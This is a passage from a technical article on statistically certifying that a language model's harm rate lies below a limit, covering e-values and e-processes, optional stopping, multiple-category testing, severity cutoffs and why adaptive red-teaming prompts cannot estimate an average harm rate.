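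Waudby-Smith and colleagues describe a method that needs no bound on the weights. The evaluator bets on the weighted harmless responses, w × (1 − h), whose average is 1 − θ. A large weight then raises the wealth instead of making it negative, so the bet is valid however large the weights are. However, the method is extremely slow for rare harms. If the altered model produces harm half the time, harmless responses have a weight of about 2, so each trial's outcome is either 0 or about 2. The evaluator is trying to detect a difference of 0.00001 in the average of these outcomes, and reaching an e-value of 20 would take roughly 60 billion trials.

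Rare-event methods can show that a model fails much more easily than they can show that it passes. Nazeri and colleagues search for harmful responses to a given prompt and add up the exact probabilities the model assigns to those they find. The total cannot exceed the true probability of harm for that prompt, because any harmful responses they missed would only add to it. The model therefore fails for that prompt, with no sampling error, if the total is above the limit, but a total below the limit is inconclusive because the missed responses could bring the true probability above it.

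## Stopping early or testing longer after looking at the results

So far the evaluator has fixed the number of trials in advance. But an evaluator who sees one harmful output in 300 trials will be tempted to run more, and one who sees no harmful outputs in many trials will want to stop and save money. Adding trials after a disappointing result raises the risk of a false certificate under the exact test, but an evaluator who bets on each trial can stop or continue at will.

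### Two looks at one model

Suppose a model's true harm rate is exactly 1%, so any certificate of "below 1%" is false. The evaluator runs 299 trials and certifies the model if none of the outputs is harmful. Otherwise, the evaluator extends the run to 473 trials and certifies the model if at most one of the 473 outputs is harmful.

Each test keeps its promise when used alone. The model passes the 299-trial test 4.95% of the time and the 473-trial test 4.98% of the time. But this evaluator issues a certificate if the model passes either of them, which can happen in two ways:

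1. The first 299 trials are all clean. The probability is 0.99²⁹⁹, or 4.95%.
2. The first 299 trials include one harmful output and the next 174 are clean. The probability is 299 × 0.01 × 0.99⁴⁷², or 2.60%.

The total is 7.6%, about one and a half times the declared 5%. The table shows what happens if the evaluator keeps extending the run to the next length at which the exact test allows one more harmful output.

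| Trials so far | Harmful outputs allowed | Chance of a false certificate by this point |
|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 5.0% |
| 473 | 1 | 7.6% |
| 628 | 2 | 9.3% |
| 773 | 3 | 10.7% |

The risk grows more slowly with each look because the looks share most of their data, but it never stops growing. An evaluator who keeps testing and checking indefinitely will eventually certify a model whose harm rate is exactly at the limit. Ramdas and Wang describe the same problem in a psychology laboratory, where a scientist recalculates the p-value after every few subjects and stops once it is low enough, a practice sometimes called sampling to a foregone conclusion. They add that a reader can rarely detect this from the data. For example, a report of one harmful output in 473 trials looks the same whether or not the evaluator planned 473 trials.

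### Planning the looks in advance

Clinical researchers routinely solve this problem without e-values by using a group sequential design, in which they schedule their looks at the results beforehand and divide the error level among them. For example, an evaluator could plan to certify a model after 368 trials if none produced a harmful output, or after 497 trials if at most one did. A model whose harm rate is exactly at the 1% limit would pass at least one of these checks 4.99% of the time.

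This takes 69 more trials than the exact test if no output is harmful and 24 more if one is. The betting method that spreads its dollar evenly over every rate up to 1% needs 449 trials in the first case and 683 in the second. A planned schedule also outperformed the e-value in Sokolova and Sokolov's drug-trial simulations. An evaluator who knows there will be two looks at the results, and can resist a third, should probably use a planned schedule.

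However, the plan covers only the scheduled looks. If the evaluator reaches 497 trials with two harmful outputs and the developer offers to pay for 300 more, the plan has no allowed error probability left for the extra trials.

### Why a bettor may stop at any time

An e-process is a running e-value that remains an e-value whenever testing stops. The evaluator's wealth from betting on harmful outputs is already an e-process. When the model's harm rate is at or above the limit, each trial multiplies that wealth by at most 1 on average, whatever happened in earlier trials. Stopping is the same as betting nothing from then on, which multiplies the wealth by exactly 1. So whatever rule the evaluator uses to decide when to stop, the average final wealth is no more than the starting wealth.

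A series of e-values is not automatically an e-process. For example, an e-value could equal 20 if the exact test passes and 0 otherwise. Its average is 0.99 at 299 trials and just under 1 at 473, so it is valid at either length if the evaluator chose that length beforehand. But an evaluator who stops at whichever test passes first gets 20 in 7.6% of runs, for an average of 1.5, which is above the limit of 1. The bets avoid this problem because the bets after trial 299 start with the wealth left at that point.

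The decision to stop may depend on anything known so far, including the results, the budget and a call from the developer, but not on later trials. This matters because evaluators often generate and grade thousands of responses in parallel. Someone who has graded all 1,000 responses in a test can't then claim to have stopped at trial 612 because the wealth was highest there, since knowing that it was the highest requires the later results.

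Another evaluator can also take over. Ramdas and Wang prove that someone may look at an e-process, design a new one in response, multiply the two, and repeat this as often as they like. Suppose the first evaluator committed to betting on a harm rate of 0.5% and saw one harmful output in 300 trials. The wealth is then 2.26, and 434 more clean trials would bring it to 20. A second laboratory could continue from 2.26 with a different bet, chosen after reading the first 300 transcripts, but it would have to keep the result even if the new trials went badly.

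### Ville's inequality

Markov's inequality limits how often an e-value is large at one chosen moment. Ville's inequality, which the mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939, limits how often an e-process is ever large:

P(wealth reaches 1/α at any time) ≤ α

If an evaluator's rule is to stop the first time the wealth reaches 1/α, the wealth when testing ends is an e-value, so its average is at most 1. By Markov's inequality, it is 1/α or more with probability at most α.

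An evaluator can therefore set the error level at 5%, check the wealth after every trial and certify as soon as it reaches 20. The risk of ever issuing a false certificate is at most 5%, even if testing never ends. By contrast, Sokolova and Sokolov warn that a Bayesian rule such as "stop when the probability of success exceeds 95%" does not automatically keep the error rate at 5%, and that researchers have to calibrate it by simulation for each design.

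Checking after every trial also recovers some of the power that e-values lose. The table compares two ways of using the bet on 0.5% with at most 1,000 trials.

| | Check once, after 1,000 trials | Check after every trial |
|---|---|---|
| False certificates, true rate 1% | 0.27% | 1.0% |
| Certificates, true rate 0.2% | 68% | 76% |
| Average trials used, true rate 0.2% | 1,000 | about 780 |

With 1,000 trials, the exact test has a 95% chance of certifying the model whose harm rate is 0.2%, so it is still much more likely than the e-process to certify that model if the number of trials is fixed. The e-process leaves more of its error level unused, which allows for further testing. With no cap on the number of trials, it would eventually give a false certificate to a model exactly at the limit just under 5% of the time.

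### Bounds that hold at every moment

An evaluator who also wants to choose the harm limit after seeing results can recalculate the equivalence curve after each trial and read off the upper bound at the 5% level. This bound is the lowest limit whose wealth is at least 20. The successive bounds form a confidence sequence. With probability at least 95%, every bound is above the true harm rate θ, so the evaluator may stop and report whenever the bound is low enough. A bound can be too low only if the wealth for the limit θ has reached 20, and by Ville's inequality the probability that this ever happens is at most 5%.

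Because all the bounds hold simultaneously, the evaluator may keep the lowest one so far. Suppose the evaluator sets each bet at half the limit. After 300 trials without a harmful output, the bound is 1.97%. If trial 301 produces a harmful output, the new bound rises to 2.41%, but the evaluator can still certify a harm rate below 1.97% at the 5% level. An ordinary Clopper-Pearson bound does not have this guarantee if the evaluator recalculates it after every trial.

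Some confidence sequences are far too wide for rare harms. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a procedure that samples answers to a prompt until it can show that the rate of hallucinations, or invented facts, is below or above a limit. Like a harm rate, this is the rate of a yes-or-no outcome. But the margin depends only on the number of samples and the error level, as if a rare event varied as much as a coin toss. At the 5% level, certifying a 1% limit with this margin would take about 32,000 clean trials, compared with 595 for the bet on half the limit.

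### The highest value and the current value

Wealth can fall as well as rise. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) notes that evidence against a null hypothesis may shrink as data accumulate, just as a gambler with favourable odds can lose money. Whether the evaluator may use the highest wealth reached depends on when they chose the error level.

Suppose the evaluator bets that the model never produces harm and fixes the level at 5%. The first 299 trials are clean and raise the wealth to 20.2, but trial 300 produces a harmful output and reduces it to zero. The evaluator can still certify "below 1%" at the 5% level because the wealth reached 20, and by Ville's inequality the probability of that ever happening is at most 5% if the harm rate is 1% or more. In general, 1 divided by the highest wealth so far is a valid p-value whenever testing stops, as *Statistically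 Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) proves.

Now suppose the evaluator had not fixed a level. After 230 clean trials the wealth is 10.1, but trial 231 produces a harmful output. The evaluator then proposes a certificate at the 10% level because the wealth was once above 10. This breaks the guarantee, because the e-value is now zero and supports no certificate at any level.

To calculate the damage for this bet, suppose the model's harm rate is exactly at the 1% limit and the evaluator always reports the highest wealth reached.

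1. If the first harmful output comes at trial t, the highest wealth is 1/0.99ᵗ⁻¹. The probability of this is 0.01 × 0.99ᵗ⁻¹, so each possible t contributes exactly 0.01 to the average.
2. A clean run of n trials has a wealth of 1/0.99ⁿ and a probability of 0.99ⁿ, so it contributes exactly 1.
3. The average of the highest wealth is therefore 1 + 0.01n.

The highest wealth reached averages 4 with 300 trials and 11 with 1,000. An evaluator who declares an error level of 1 divided by the highest wealth therefore has an average size distortion of 4 or 11, respectively, when the maximum allowed is 1. *Combining Evidence Across Filtrations* (2024) gives the general result that the average of the highest value can grow without limit.

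The evaluator could have stopped at trial 230 and certified at the 10% level, since the wealth at that point is an e-value, but would have given up the chance to reach a wealth of 20 at trial 299. Someone who keeps testing and quotes the peak afterwards gets the benefit of both choices. Ramdas and Wang compare this to judging a company by the most it was ever worth. Koning shows that the restriction on quoting the peak is unavoidable, because a p-value that stays valid when the evaluator chooses both the level and the stopping time after seeing the results must be the reciprocal of an e-process.

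An evaluator may also stop at any time and then pick any limit and level from the equivalence curve, as long as the curve uses the current wealth at each limit.

An evaluator who worries about losing a good result can buy insurance. A function called an adjuster, chosen in advance, turns the highest wealth back into an e-process by shrinking it. *Carefree multiple testing with e-processes* (2025) gives the condition that the best adjusters A satisfy:

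∫₁^∞ A(e)/e² de = 1

Half the square root of the highest wealth reached so far is one example. Running more trials can never lower it. But a peak wealth of 100 gives an e-value of only 5, and a certificate at the 5% level requires a peak of 1,600. The evaluator in the example would need 735 clean trials instead of 299, which seems like a lot of extra testing for someone who could fix the error level in advance.

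### Stopping for bad news

Sequential testing also saves trials on models that will fail. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, from the 1940s, uses the same likelihood ratio as the bets but adds a lower boundary. For error rates of 5% in each direction, the evaluator certifies when the wealth reaches 20 and gives up when it falls to 0.05. Giving up can't cause a false certificate, but it reduces power somewhat, since a good model may hit the lower boundary by bad luck.

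Ramdas and Wang use a coin that lands heads either 50% or 60% of the time to illustrate how much stopping early can shorten a test. The best test with a fixed number of tosses needs 280. In their simulations, Wald's test needed an average of 138 tosses for the fair coin, 139 for the biased one, and 235 for a coin that landed heads 55% of the time, a case the test was not designed for. Wald proved that when there are only two possible rates, no other test with equally low error rates needs fewer trials on average.

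The savings are similar for harm rates. To distinguish a rate of 0.5% from one of 1%, with a 5% chance of error in each direction, a fixed test needs about 3,100 trials. Wald's test needs about 1,800 on average if the true rate is 0.5%. If the true rate is 5%, it rejects the 0.5% rate after 100 to 125.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi use Wald's test for the sequential version of their test that a dangerous capability is absent. They report that it needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent. This result applies directly to harm rates, which have the same form as a capability's success rate. But the saving depends on the fixed plan used for comparison. No test at the 5% level can certify a 1% limit after fewer than 299 clean trials, so an evaluator who planned 299 trials and expects no harm cannot expect to save any by stopping early.

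### Choosing which questions to grade

Other recent methods decide when to stop and also which test items to evaluate next. Most of the experiments measured accuracy, not harm.

In *Cer-Eval*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) divide a benchmark into groups of questions on which the model seems to perform similarly. Their algorithm repeatedly samples from the group that contributes most to the uncertainty, updates the groups, and stops when the confidence interval is narrow enough. They measured GPT-4o's accuracy on MMLU and MATH, and how often its answers beat a reference model's on AlpacaEval. The method saved 20% to 40% of the test items overall, but only 10% on AlpacaEval at one of the reported precision levels.

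Wang and colleagues' proof assumes that someone supplies the groups, but in practice the algorithm learns them from the same results it uses to calculate the interval. A group can therefore look more uniform than it is because the algorithm put similar results together, which the proof doesn't account for. Wang and colleagues found no failures in their experiments, but they ran each simulation only 20 times. A method that fails 5% of the time has a 36% chance of showing no failures in 20 runs.

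*CELEUS* (2026) reports a stricter check, using a simulation designed to expose the problem. Cer-Eval's 95% intervals missed the true value 16.1% of the time when testing stopped. They may not miss this often on real benchmarks, but the stated 95% coverage is not guaranteed when the algorithm is used as people would use it.

CELEUS itself is a method that builds its intervals from e-processes. It starts with a fixed pool of test items and a cheap guess, called a surrogate score, at the result for each item. It then repeats four steps:

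1. It picks an item at random, favouring those where the guess seems likely to be wrong. For instance, the tested model may be confident while a smaller model gives a different answer. Every remaining item keeps at least 40% of the chance it would have under uniform sampling.
2. It estimates the pool's total from the real results so far and the surrogate scores for everything else.
3. It grades the chosen item and corrects the estimate by the error in that item's surrogate score, divided by the item's probability of being picked. If the score was 0.3 too low and the probability was 1 in 200, the correction adds 60 to the total.
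4. It bets on the corrected estimate and stops once the interval is narrow enough.

The correction makes each estimate right on average, however poor the guesses are. Bad guesses make the interval shrink more slowly but do not make it invalid. In the simulation where Cer-Eval missed 16.1% of the time, CELEUS missed 2.1%.

The table shows the median number of evaluated items needed for a 95% interval five percentage points wide. The standard method also uses betting, but with uniform sampling and without surrogate scores.

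| Test | What it measures | Standard betting | CELEUS, uniform sampling and no surrogate | Full CELEUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Errors in judging sentiment | 6,889 | 3,844 | 3,156 |
| MMLU | Errors on multiple-choice questions | 8,144 | 5,110 | 3,242 |
| AG News | Errors in sorting news by topic | 15,336 | 8,298 | 5,840 |
| RealToxicityPrompts | Average toxicity score | 745.5 | 765 | 529 |

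On the three accuracy tests, full CELEUS needed 54% to 62% fewer evaluated items than standard betting. On MMLU it also needed 16% to 37% fewer than Cer-Eval, depending on the models. The experiments first ran the tested model on the whole pool, so CELEUS reduced only the amount of grading, which is still worthwhile if people do the grading.

Of the four tests, only the toxicity test concerns harm, and it measures an average score from an automatic grader, not the share of harmful outputs. The saving on that test was 29%, but the CELEUS paper reports tuning a setting on the same prompts, which may have inflated the figure.

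These intervals are also too wide for a typical harm limit. The average toxicity was 4.7%, about the width of the interval. Evaluating more items narrows the interval only up to a point, because CELEUS adds a fixed margin for the difference between the pool and the wider population of prompts. With the 99,442 prompts in this pool, the margin is 0.47 percentage points. Even if every prompt produced a clean result, CELEUS could not certify a limit below 0.47%, whereas the exact bound for that many clean independent trials is 0.003%.

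It is also unclear how much it helps to select questions cleverly. In the CELEUS experiments, the version with uniform sampling and no surrogate achieved most of the savings on the accuracy tests. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used earlier models' records on a benchmark to predict which questions a new model would get right, and built confidence sequences for the new model's accuracy. They tested question selection more directly by comparing uniform sampling with rules that favour informative questions, including mixtures that adapt as results come in.

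No rule was best on all of Hsu and Shekhar's synthetic datasets, and uniform sampling was often competitive. Selective rules can backfire because they give some questions a very small chance of being picked. If one of those questions comes up, it can produce a huge correction, so the evaluator must bet cautiously. Hsu and Shekhar call their paper preliminary, and it contains no tests on harmful outputs. For now, an evaluator certifying a low harm rate has little reason to give up uniform sampling, which keeps the count of harmful outputs simple enough for the exact bets.

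## Choosing which categories, models or severity cutoffs to report

An evaluator who tests a model for ten kinds of harm may want to publish only the certificates that came out well. Suppose the model's harm rate is exactly 1% for every kind, and the evaluator runs 300 separate trials on each. For any one kind, there is a 4.9% chance that none of the trials shows harm, which leads to a false certificate of "below 1%". The chance of at least one false certificate among the ten is 39.5%.

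### The best of several e-values

Switching to e-values does not solve this problem by itself. If we bet that the model never produces harm, the e-value for each kind of harm is 20.4 after a clean run and 0 otherwise, which averages 1. The largest of the ten e-values has an average of 8.1, which is above the limit of 1, so it is not an e-value.

The average of the largest e-value can be even higher if the results depend on each other. Suppose that in every run exactly one of ten e-values equals 10 and the rest equal 0, with each equally likely to be the 10. Each e-value averages 1, but the largest is always 10. This is the worst case, because the largest of m e-values is never more than their sum, and the sum averages at most m.

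An evaluator who picks one category out of m must divide its e-value by m, and can certify the category at level α only if the result is at least 1/α. The original e-value must therefore be at least m/α, which is 200 for ten categories at the 5% level. By Markov's inequality, each unsafe category's e-value reaches m/α with probability at most α/m, so the chance that any of them does is at most α. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection From Tuning to Guarantees* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026) gives this rule and proof. The evaluator may also choose α after seeing the results, because a false certificate requires 1/α to be at most the category's e-value divided by m, and the sum of all the unsafe categories' e-values, divided by m, has an expected value of at most 1.

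The correction requires fewer extra trials than one might expect, because e-values grow exponentially with the number of clean trials. At a 1% limit, one category needs 299 clean trials, while a category picked from ten needs 528, from a hundred 757, and from a thousand 986. The same rule applies when a developer tests several checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during training, and reports the safest. It holds even if every checkpoint answers the same prompts. The number of candidates, m, must include every one the developer could have reported, even those it dropped without disclosing them.

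Using fresh data can require even fewer trials. A developer with ten checkpoints could run 100 trials on each, pick the best, and test only that one on 299 new prompts. This takes 1,299 trials, compared with 5,280 for running 528 on each checkpoint. However, the first 1,000 trials don't count towards the certificate, and the developer gets only one attempt.

Fixed sequence testing allows more attempts. The developer ranks the checkpoints using the first batch, tests them in that order on new data at the full 5% level, and stops at the first failure. The developer can issue a false certificate only if the first unsafe checkpoint in the order passes, which happens at most 5% of the time. However, if a bad checkpoint near the top fails, the developer never tests the good ones below it.

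### Choosing a model's settings

Farzaneh and Simeone mainly study settings that developers adjust after training, such as a language model's temperature, which controls how random its answers are. Developers usually pick the setting with the best observed result. Farzaneh and Simeone instead test, for each setting, the null hypothesis that its true risk is above a limit. They correct for the number of settings and let the developer choose any setting for which the test rejects that hypothesis.

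They compared the two approaches over 100 random divisions of the data in each of three experiments. A failure is a run in which the chosen setting missed its target.

| What the setting had to achieve | Failures allowed | Usual tuning | Certified selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassify at most 20% of clothing images | 20% | 53% | 3% |
| Keep a wireless network's average delay at or below 10 milliseconds | 20% | 66% | 0% |
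| Compress data while keeping enough information about a target | 10% | 27% | 7% |

The gaps are large, but the first, from the image experiment, can arise only when no setting passes the test. Farzaneh and Simeone chose the setting with the lowest observed error among those that passed. If any setting passes, the one with the lowest observed error does too, and usual tuning picks the same one. Certified selection therefore avoided bad settings in that experiment by declining to choose, which is proper for a certificate but doesn't help find a better setting.

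None of the three experiments measured harmful outputs, but the method applies directly to harm rates. A harm rate is an average risk in which each harmful output has a loss of 1 and every other output has a loss of 0.

### A list of certified categories

An evaluator who wants to publish a list of certificates may accept an occasional false one, provided that false ones make up a small share of the list. The average of this share over repeated evaluations is the false discovery rate, with an empty list counting as zero. The e-BH procedure controls it. It adapts a method that Benjamini and Hochberg published for p-values in 1995, and has three steps:

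1. Sort the m e-values from largest to smallest.
2. Compare the k-th largest with m/(kα). For ten categories at the 5% level, this is 200 for the first, 100 for the second and 20 for the tenth.
3. Find the last rank at which the e-value is high enough, and certify every category down to that rank.

The table applies it to ten kinds of harm with 1,000 trials each, a 1% limit and a bet on a harm rate of 0.5%.

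| Rank | Harmful outputs | E-value | E-value needed at the 5% level | Lowest level for a list that ends here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 154 | 200 | 6.5% |
| 2 | 0 | 154 | 100 | 3.2% |
| 3 | 0 | 154 | 66.7 | 2.2% |
| 4 | 1 | 77 | 50 | 3.3% |
| 5 | 1 | 77 | 40 | 2.6% |
| 6 | 2 | 38 | 33.3 | 4.4% |
| 7 | 3 | 19 | 28.6 | 7.5% |
| 8 | 5 | 4.7 | 25 | 26.6% |
| 9 | 8 | 0.58 | 22.2 | None |
| 10 | 12 | 0.04 | 20 | None |

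The sixth rank is the last to pass, so the evaluator certifies six categories. The first rank fails its own comparison, but its category still gets a certificate because later ranks pass. Under the rule for a single pick, which requires an e-value of 200, none of the ten categories would get a certificate.

Ramdas and Wang give a short proof that the procedure works:

1. If the evaluator certifies R categories at level α, each has an e-value of at least m/(αR). So 1/R is at most α/m times that e-value.
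2. Each false certificate adds 1/R to the false share. The false share is therefore at most α/m times the sum of the e-values of all the unsafe categories.
3. There are at most m unsafe categories, and each one's e-value averages at most 1. The false share therefore averages at most α.

The proof does not require the categories to be independent. This is useful when an evaluator grades the same transcripts for all ten kinds of harm, since a response that explains how to make a weapon may also encourage violence. The p-value version needs independence or a particular kind of positive dependence. Without either, an evaluator with m categories has to divide α by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, which is 2.9 for ten categories and 5.2 for a hundred.

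Even with that division, the corrected p-value procedure does slightly better than e-BH in this example. At a 5% level fixed beforehand, it certifies seven categories and e-BH certifies six. Exact tests at 0.5% each also certify six, and they keep the chance of any false certificate below 5%. The reason to use e-BH here is therefore that it allows the level to be chosen after seeing the results.

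An evaluator may look at the whole last column of the table before deciding where to stop, for example by declaring 7.5% to include the seventh category. The guarantee then applies to the false share divided by the declared level, rather than to the false share itself. This ratio averages at most 1, however the evaluator picks the level. The proof is the same except that the second step is divided by α, so its right-hand side no longer depends on the level.

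Adding easy categories can weaken the correction for choosing which ones to report. If a developer adds ninety kinds of harm that the model never produces, the e-value needed for the seventh of the original categories falls from 28.6 to 20.6. It can never fall below 20, the requirement for a single category tested alone, but at 20.6 the correction is almost gone. A reader who cares most about one kind of harm, such as biological weapons, should ask for a separate certificate with its own error level, because a false share of 5% across a hundred categories gives little assurance about any one of them.

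### Selecting individual outputs

The same procedure can select individual items from a batch, such as answers that nobody has checked. Zhu and Simeone (2026), in *Beyond Fixed False Discovery Rates*, start with a labelled sample, whose outcomes are known, and an unlabelled batch of new items. They aim to select new items that meet some requirement, with few mistakes.

A model predicts how likely each item is to meet the requirement. Labelled items that failed it get a score that rises steeply with the prediction, and those that met it get a score close to zero. Each new item gets the score it would have if it failed. Its e-value is that score divided by the average score of the labelled items and the new item together. A large e-value means that the prediction is much more favourable than it usually was for labelled items that failed. The only assumption about the data is that the new and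 labelled items are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information.

For each k, the k largest of these e-values give a possible list with a declared false share of m/(k × the k-th largest e-value), as in the last column of the table. The user picks the list that best balances length against mistakes.

Zhu and Simeone compared their method with three others that also let the user choose late, on records of student job placements and readings from space shuttle sensors:

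- The naive method reports the ordinary p-value level for whichever list the user picks. Its ratio of true to declared false share averaged more than 1, so it broke the guarantee.
- The second method chooses the level on half of the labelled data and calibrates on the other half. It kept the guarantee, but on the shuttle data it often missed the required list length.
- The third method uses a bound that holds for every possible list at once with 90% probability. It also kept the guarantee, but declared false shares much higher than the true ones.

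Their own method kept the average ratio below 1, but closer to 1 than the other two valid methods, and it always produced a long enough list. They also compared it with ordinary conformal selection, which fixes the level in advance, on simulated data and on a set of molecules. The fixed-level method sometimes returned too few items. Choosing the level after seeing the results avoided this, but on the molecules it produced lists with a higher share of false selections.

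Zhu and Simeone add that the average declared level is approximately an upper bound on the false discovery rate. The approximation is poor if the declared level varies a lot. Suppose a user declares 5% in half of all runs, with no false discoveries, and 20% in the other half, where 40% of discoveries are false. The ratio of the false share to the declared level averages 1, which the guarantee allows. But the false share averages 20%, while the declared level averages 12.5%.

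A yes-or-no requirement treats all mistakes as equally bad. Bai and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, instead give each item a risk between 0 and 1 and build e-values whose product with the unknown risk averages at most 1. These e-values can be used to limit either the total risk of the items a user accepts or the average risk per accepted item. Limiting the total suits a user who can tolerate a fixed amount of total harm, but it could still allow a few very risky items, so limiting the average suits a user who wants every accepted item to be low-risk.

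In a drug-discovery dataset, Bai and Jin's method kept the average cost wasted on inactive compounds below the target. They also propose using it for radiology reports written by a language model, where the risk is how much a report differs in meaning from an expert's. Zhu and Simeone extend their own method, which lets users choose the level after seeing the results, to graded risks like these. They point out that Bai and Jin build their e-values for one level, so a user who changes the level has to recompute them.

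### Averages, products and the lowest e-value

An evaluator can combine ten e-values by averaging them, but the average tests only the claim that every null hypothesis is true, here that all ten kinds of harm occur at a rate of 1% or more. The ten e-values in the table average 68, which is good evidence that at least one kind of harm is below 1%, but doesn't show which one or that the model is safe.

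To certify that all ten categories are below the limit, the evaluator should use the lowest e-value. If any category is unsafe, the lowest e-value is no higher than that category's own, so it averages at most 1 and needs no correction for the number of categories. The lowest e-value in the table is 0.04, so the model does not get this certificate.

Averages can still be used to certify individual categories. Ramdas and Wang describe a rule that averages the e-values in every group containing a given category and keeps the lowest average. The evaluator certifies the category if that lowest average is at least 1/α. For an unsafe category, one of these groups is the set of all unsafe categories, whose average is a valid e-value. No unsafe category's lowest average can exceed that e-value, so the chance of even one false certificate is at most α. In the example, the rule certifies the top five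 categories at the 5% level, one fewer than e-BH, but with a much stronger guarantee.

When several e-values test the same claim, the evaluator can multiply them if the evaluations are independent and average them otherwise, as with the curves of Koobs and Koning. Ramdas and Wang prove that if nothing is known about the dependence between the e-values, no valid method beats a weighted average of them, which may also include the constant 1.

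If one laboratory's e-value is 0, the product of all the laboratories' e-values is 0. The evaluator can avoid this by staking only a fraction λ of the wealth on each laboratory's result, with λ set before the result arrives. This means multiplying by 1 − λ + λe instead of e. Ramdas and Wang illustrate this with e-values that are equally likely to be 4 or 0. The plain product of ten such e-values has a 99.9% chance of being 0. Staking a third of the wealth each time turns $1 into $4.21 after five 4s and five 0s.

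The second mistake is leaving out unfavourable results. Suppose five laboratories each run 300 trials on a model whose harm rate is exactly at the 1% limit, each betting that the model never produces harm, and the developer multiplies only the e-values above 1. The product averages about 28, so it is not an e-value. It has to include every laboratory's result that the developer would have used had it been favourable.

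### Moving the severity cutoff

Unlike categories, severity cutoffs have a natural order. Raising the cutoff can only lower the number of outputs counted as harmful and the true harm rate. An evaluator who has fixed the limit and the error level can therefore choose the cutoff after seeing the scores without raising the risk of a false certificate.

In the original example, one output scored 6 and the evaluator raised the cutoff from 6 to 7. With no harmful output left, the evaluator certifies that fewer than 1% of outputs score 7 or higher. The proof that this is sound has three steps:

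1. Let c* be the highest cutoff at which the true harm rate is still at or above the limit. A certificate is false only if its cutoff is c* or lower.
2. At any such cutoff, the harmful count is at least as high as at c*. So if the run passes there, it also passes at c*.
3. The cutoff c* does not depend on the data, so the run passes there with probability at most α.

The reasoning is the same as for nested harm limits. It also resembles fixed sequence testing, with the severity scale setting the order. It still holds for an error level chosen after the results if the evaluator uses e-values with the same bet at every cutoff, because the e-value at c* is then at least as high as the e-value at any lower cutoff.

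The lowest cutoff that passes is in effect an upper confidence bound on a quantile, the score that all but a given share of outputs stay below. Farzaneh and Simeone use such bounds to choose settings for a wireless network. With a setting certified for an average delay of at most 10 milliseconds, more than a tenth of data packets still took longer than that. When they certified the 90th percentile of delay instead, it stayed below 10 milliseconds.

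The evaluator has to state the cutoff as prominently as the limit. Almost any model can pass if the cutoff is high enough, and a reader who assumes that "harmful" still means a score of 6 or higher will misread a valid certificate. The proof also assumes that the scores stay fixed, so it doesn't cover re-reading the awkward output and lowering its score to 5. That change should be treated with grader mistakes.

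The guarantee fails if the evaluator chooses both the cutoff and the limit after seeing the results. "Below 1.6% at a score of 6" and "below 1% at a score of 7" are not nested, since either can be true without the other. Suppose 1.6% of a model's outputs score 6 or higher and 1% score 7 or higher, which makes both certificates false. In 300 trials, the model passes the first test 4.7% of the time and the second 4.9% of the time. An evaluator who reports whichever test passes issues a false certificate 7.3% of the time, more than the promised 5%.

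One correction is a band that covers the true harm rate at every cutoff at once. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, a standard result about how far observed proportions can differ from true ones, gives such a band by adding a fixed margin of √[ln(1/α)/(2n)] to the observed rate. At the 5% level with 1,000 trials, the margin is 3.9 percentage points. Even with no harmful outputs, the evaluator could not certify a limit below 3.9%, and certifying a limit of 1% would take about 15,000 trials.

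For low limits, naming a few cutoffs in advance and dividing the error level among them works much better. With three cutoffs, each gets 1.67% of a 5% error level, and a cutoff with no harmful outputs in 1,000 trials supports a limit of 0.41%. Certifying a 1% limit takes 408 trials with no harmful outputs, compared with 299 for a single cutoff. Keeping all ten cutoffs on a ten-point scale open takes only 528. An evaluator who also wants to leave the error level open can divide the e-value for each combination of cutoff and limit by the number of cutoffs.

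## Red-teaming that adapts to earlier results

The evaluator may also choose each prompt based on the responses to earlier ones, as red-teamers do when they drop failed attacks and build on near misses. This is a good way to find harmful behaviour, but the results no longer estimate how often a randomly drawn prompt leads to harm.

### Why chosen prompts do not estimate an average

Suppose half of the prompts in the stated source lead to harm 0.2% of the time and the other half 3% of the time. The overall harm rate is 1.6%, so a certificate of "below 1%" would be false. A red-teamer gets a promising response to a prompt of the safer kind and spends the next 300 trials on similar prompts. There is a 55% chance that none of the 300 produces harm. In that case, the bet that the model never produces harm returns 20.4 times its stake, enough for a certificate at the 5% level. The return averages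 about 11 times the stake, so it is not an e-value, whose average could be at most 1 here.

The bet is fair only if each trial has at least a 1% chance of harm when the harm rate is at or above the limit, whatever the earlier results were. Drawing each prompt at random from the source ensures this, but a prompt that someone picked may have a chance of harm far below the average.

Red-teaming can understate a model's harm rate, even though attackers look for the prompts most likely to cause harm. It would err on the safe side if every prompt they chose were at least as dangerous as the average one. But attackers can't know beforehand how dangerous a prompt is, and a near miss can lead them to an area where the model is well defended.

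If a program picks the prompts and records the probability of each pick, the evaluator can correct the average by reweighting the results, as in importance sampling. *CELEUS* uses a more elaborate form of this method. If the program picks the safer kind of prompt 90% of the time, those results get a weight of 0.5/0.9, or 0.56, and the others get a weight of 0.5/0.1, or 5, which brings the average back to 1.6%.

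Every prompt needs some chance of being selected, and very small chances force smaller bets. For a 1% harm limit, Hsu and Shekhar's formula caps the bet at about 0.5 under uniform sampling. If even one prompt has only a hundredth of its uniform chance, the cap falls to about 0.01. Human red-teamers cannot use the correction, because nobody knows the probability that a person who has just read a transcript will write a particular prompt next.

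### Two null hypotheses

In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) accept that arbitrary sampling cannot test average performance. They use it instead to test whether there is a sizeable group of inputs on which the model does badly.

Each response gets a score, for example 1 if it is acceptable and 0 if it is not. V(S) is the average score on a subgroup S of the inputs, and μ(S) is that subgroup's share of all inputs. A failure mode is a subgroup that makes up at least a share ε of the inputs and has an average score below a threshold v. The model's null hypothesis is that there are no failure modes:

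- Null: V(S) ≥ v for every S with μ(S) ≥ ε
- Alternative: V(S) < v for at least one such S

If harmless responses score 1, a threshold of 0.99 corresponds to a 1% harm limit for every large enough subgroup. The audit's null hypothesis is that all these subgroups meet the limit, whereas a certificate has to reject the hypothesis that the model is unsafe. An audit that fails to reject its null hypothesis therefore has not shown that the model is safe.

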